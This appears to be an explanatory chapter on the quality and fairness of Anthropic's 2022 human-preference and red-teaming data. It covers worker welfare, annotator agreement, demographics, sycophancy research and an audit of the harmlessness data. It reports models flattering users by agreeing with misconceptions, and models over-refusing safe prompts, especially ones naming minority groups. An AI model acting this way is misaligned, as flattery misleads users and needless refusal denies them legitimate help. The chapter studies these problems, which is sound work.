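For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Yang and colleagues held individual design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. Many workers wanted specific warnings, and some wanted to be able to stop partway through without a penalty and still get at least partial pay. Anthropic encouraged red-teamers to take breaks and switch to other work, but Ganguli and colleagues did not say whether an MTurk worker who stopped partway through a set would be paid anything.

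Letting people choose their own topics also assumes they know their limits. One worker in the design sessions had to see a violent fight in a task before realising that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Others had grown used to harmful material, which could make its effects harder to notice. A red-teamer has some control over the subject of an attack but much less over how graphic the reply will be.

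Another worker had skipped a feedback form because the task had left them too stressed to fill it in. Designers in the earlier interviews said that people who quit a task early might never reach the form at the end. One designer got around this by making a feedback window appear when someone tried to leave. Both problems would make the results of an optional survey like Anthropic's more positive than the workers' actual experience.

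These were small studies of people who volunteered to talk, so they cannot show how often crowdworkers are harmed. They suggest inexpensive improvements to the 2022 project, such as partial pay for unfinished sets and a short survey for MTurk workers, including those who left early. One platform representative in the design sessions described a red-teaming project that gave workers access to mental health professionals. Ganguli and colleagues did not list this among their safeguards.

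## How far the workers' preferences could be trusted

Anthropic's researchers chose workers who wrote well, guessing that they would also have good judgement. They later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own. The choices matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What 63% agreement means

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that researchers and workers each miss it at the same rate, $e$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

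$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If the workers and the researchers made mistakes equally often and independently, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. At that rate, both would be right on 56.25% of pairs and both wrong on 6.25%, which gives 62.5% agreement. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If the researchers were wrong only 10% of the time, the workers must have been wrong about 34% of the time. If both groups tended to make the same mistakes, their error rates were higher than this estimate. Some pairs also have no right answer, because one person wants a brief reply and another a warm one.

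The sample was also small enough that chance could move the figure by about five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected it was a poor sample, because their preference model predicted workers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Typical agreement may have been somewhat higher.

Even so, Anthropic's researchers called the 63% agreement poor compared with similar projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group agreed about 77% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so even people who design a task can disagree about a quarter of the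 time. These figures measure agreement among people doing the same job, while Anthropic's measures agreement between researchers and workers. Summaries are also probably easier to judge than the fourth turn of an open-ended chat. Still, Anthropic's figure is only 13 points above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 23 points for a figure of 73%.

The red-team data raised a similar problem. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate the success of each on the attackers' own scale of 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

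$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often people use each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, it was 0.32. This somewhat exaggerates their differences, since the standard measure treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and the rest as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did, a kappa of 0.49 means about 77% of pairs match, against 54.5% by chance.

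Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised agreement on the yes-or-no question to 0.55, so attackers judged their success a little differently from people who read the conversation afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues described the agreement as poor to fair. Any result that rests on the attackers' ratings alone therefore calls for caution.

### Why noisy choices could still train a model

Anthropic could have dropped the workers who disagreed most with others, but that might have removed some of the best ones, since difficult subjects lowered agreement scores. The researchers also changed the models often, so a worker's scores were hard to compare from week to week.

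Random mistakes do less damage than you might expect from the agreement rate. If three people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Anthropic's preference model learned from many thousands of similar pairs, which has a comparable effect even without three votes on each pair. In the sample of 320, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which is weak evidence of this effect.

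Better evidence comes from a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had written earlier. The preference model chose the better reply 86% of the time, well above both the plain language models and the average human score of 75% that Google had reported. The researchers also decided the answers, so the test measures agreement with them on fairly clear cases. Still, the result shows that the workers' choices, though noisy, taught the model much of what the researchers had intended.

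A second test is less convincing. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned that many of the writers' questions were easy. The workers also came from the pool whose preferences had shaped the assistant, so the result is weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

Pooling workers' judgments cannot remove mistakes that most of them share. On the test where the preference model scored 86%, it made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer gave 270 as the total number of US presidential electors. The total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.

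### Whose preferences they were

Both groups of workers received a demographic survey. The select workers nearly all answered it, but only 115 of the 324 red-teamers did.

| | Red-teamers (115 answers) | Select workers (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.2% | 46.4% |
| White | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Black or African American | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0% | 7.1% |
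| Aged 55 or over | 15.7% | 0% |
| College degree or higher | 64.3% | 71.4% |

All the red-teamers lived in the United States, where about 19% of people are Hispanic, but only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic. The true number may be a little higher, because each person is listed under a single ethnicity and some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White". The education gap is harder to dismiss. The share of red-teamers with at least a college degree was about twice the census figure of 32.9% that Ganguli and colleagues cited.

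The survey gives each worker equal weight, although about 50 workers wrote most of the attacks in the dataset, and the answers do not show which respondents were among them. The researchers collected the survey anonymously, so they could not test whether workers of different ages or backgrounds attacked differently or succeeded more often.

This matters most for topics where people's backgrounds are likely to affect their judgement. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics in a sample of the attacks that reviewers labelled. The researchers had left "harmful" undefined, so a mostly white group of US residents decided which of two remarks about a minority was worse.

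### Mistakes the workers could not see

Some judgements required knowledge that the workers may not have had. Workers asked the model for instructions for building bombs or making methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that judging how dangerous the replies were required knowledge of weapons or chemistry. They did not know which workers had this expertise, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations or letting workers flag attacks that an expert should assess.

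Later researchers had the same difficulty. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also labelled 1,040 replies themselves, and noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. For weapons and hacking, they counted any reply that gave the requested steps, even if the steps would fail. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's workers would not have had to judge the chemistry, but they would have had to treat useless instructions as harmful.

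Workers could also miss mistakes in answers to ordinary questions. One of the professional writers asked about the origin of "gaol", the old spelling of "jail". The assistant fluently traced the word to Old French "gaolie" and Medieval Latin "gaolium", whereas the writer's own answer gave "gayole" and "gabiola". Bai and colleagues thought that most readers would need reference books to notice the assistant's mistakes. They concluded that once errors become this subtle, human feedback no longer penalises them properly, so training doesn't discourage the assistant from making them. This problem gets worse as models improve, because the obvious errors disappear first.

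### Whether the workers rewarded flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had released. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, then tested how well those features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful replies.

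Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 266 common misconceptions, each with one reply that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and another that persuasively agreed with it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on the 2022 data, scored the agreeing reply higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time across the whole set.

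A newer analysis is more favorable to the workers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong or need to hear a qualification. They used a language model to grade 18,060 helpfulness comparisons from the HH dataset, the public data from the April 2022 paper. The workers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two replies were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap of about 10.6 points widened to 14.5 when users made valid factual claims and narrowed to 3.4 when they made invalid moral or interpersonal ones. It was 12.5 points when little was at stake and 2.9 when a lot was.

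The workers mostly favoured agreement where it was reasonable, though there were exceptions, including a gap of 14.7 points on contested moral questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues noted that even data full of justified agreement can teach a preference model that agreement in general earns a reward.

Further training can then enlarge a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains this mathematically. If flattering replies are overrepresented among those that score highly, reinforcement learning makes them more common. In practice, Sharma and colleagues found that only some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and that the model was already sycophantic before this stage. The workers' choices were probably one cause among several.

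### An outside audit of the harmlessness data

The harmlessness half of the dataset has attracted stronger criticism. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read the replies marked as less harmful in a random tenth of its 42,000 comparisons. They judged only 11.8% of them acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by producing nonsense or saying it didn't understand. The other 43.7% were harmful.

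The audit also found that some attacks were barely adversarial. One worker asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. The dataset gives all of these equal weight.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of replies, without a separate preference model. They tested the trained models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that sound dangerous.

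| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused: full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused: full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many more safe ones. Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. In a second test, which inserted the names of different groups into the same prompts, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older".

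A likely reason is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team conversations than in the helpful ones, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of harm. To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. However, the filtering also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts.

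The three shares for the replies are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Sampling error is only about one percentage point with 4,200 replies, but the researchers did the labelling themselves, and only one person judged each reply. A second reader might have moved many replies between "acceptable" and "unhelpful", since a vague refusal could fit either label.

The finding that 43.7% were harmful also does not by itself show that the workers chose badly. A comparison records only which of two replies is less bad, and the red-team task steered conversations towards bad ones. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledged that the labels are relative, and did not blame workers for choosing a toxic reply over a failed one. A pair of harmful replies can still help train a preference model if one is clearly worse.

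The data is much less suitable for imitation, and before applying DPO, Chehbouni and colleagues trained each model to copy the preferred replies. In the harmlessness half, they had found most of those replies to be unhelpful or harmful. Anthropic used the comparisons only to train preference models, so the experiments are better evidence about what happens when other developers use the dataset this way than about Anthropic's own assistant. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused apology could be counted as a refusal. Still, Anthropic's assistant had also tended to avoid harm by claiming not to understand, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the data and not in the audit's methods.

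### What Anthropic changed

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with a language model's. It still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and AI judgements made up about 57% of all comparisons.

Anthropic's researchers had some evidence that a model could do the workers' job of comparing responses. On 438 test comparisons, large models that reasoned step by step did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers also wanted training goals that were easier to inspect, and 16 principles are easier to understand than tens of thousands of individual choices.

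Using AI judgements for harmlessness did not address flattery, which Sharma and colleagues found in the human helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic kept. Claude 2, released in 2023, was still trained with human judgements for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, which includes standards for data-work platforms, shows that people still contributed to its data, but not how much of their work was choosing between replies.

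In April 2022, Bai and colleagues had also argued that researchers alone should not decide how AI systems behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality set of human preferences, with a wider range of people having a say in how it was made. Developers could use it for both training and testing. Bai and colleagues wanted such data to be public and separate from commercial data, so that companies would not treat safety as a trade secret.

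Anthropic acted on the sharing part by releasing its helpfulness comparisons and red-team attacks. It kept control, although its researchers wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles used in *Constitutional AI*.

Community Alignment, a later preference dataset that Bhattacharjee and colleagues also analysed, draws on people in five countries. They preferred the more agreeable reply only 1.5 points more often than the less agreeable one, and on invalid moral claims they slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. The instructions and format also differed, so the wider range of people may not fully explain the difference in preferences. Asking people in more countries addresses only part of the 2022 proposal, which would also have given the public a say in which questions were asked.
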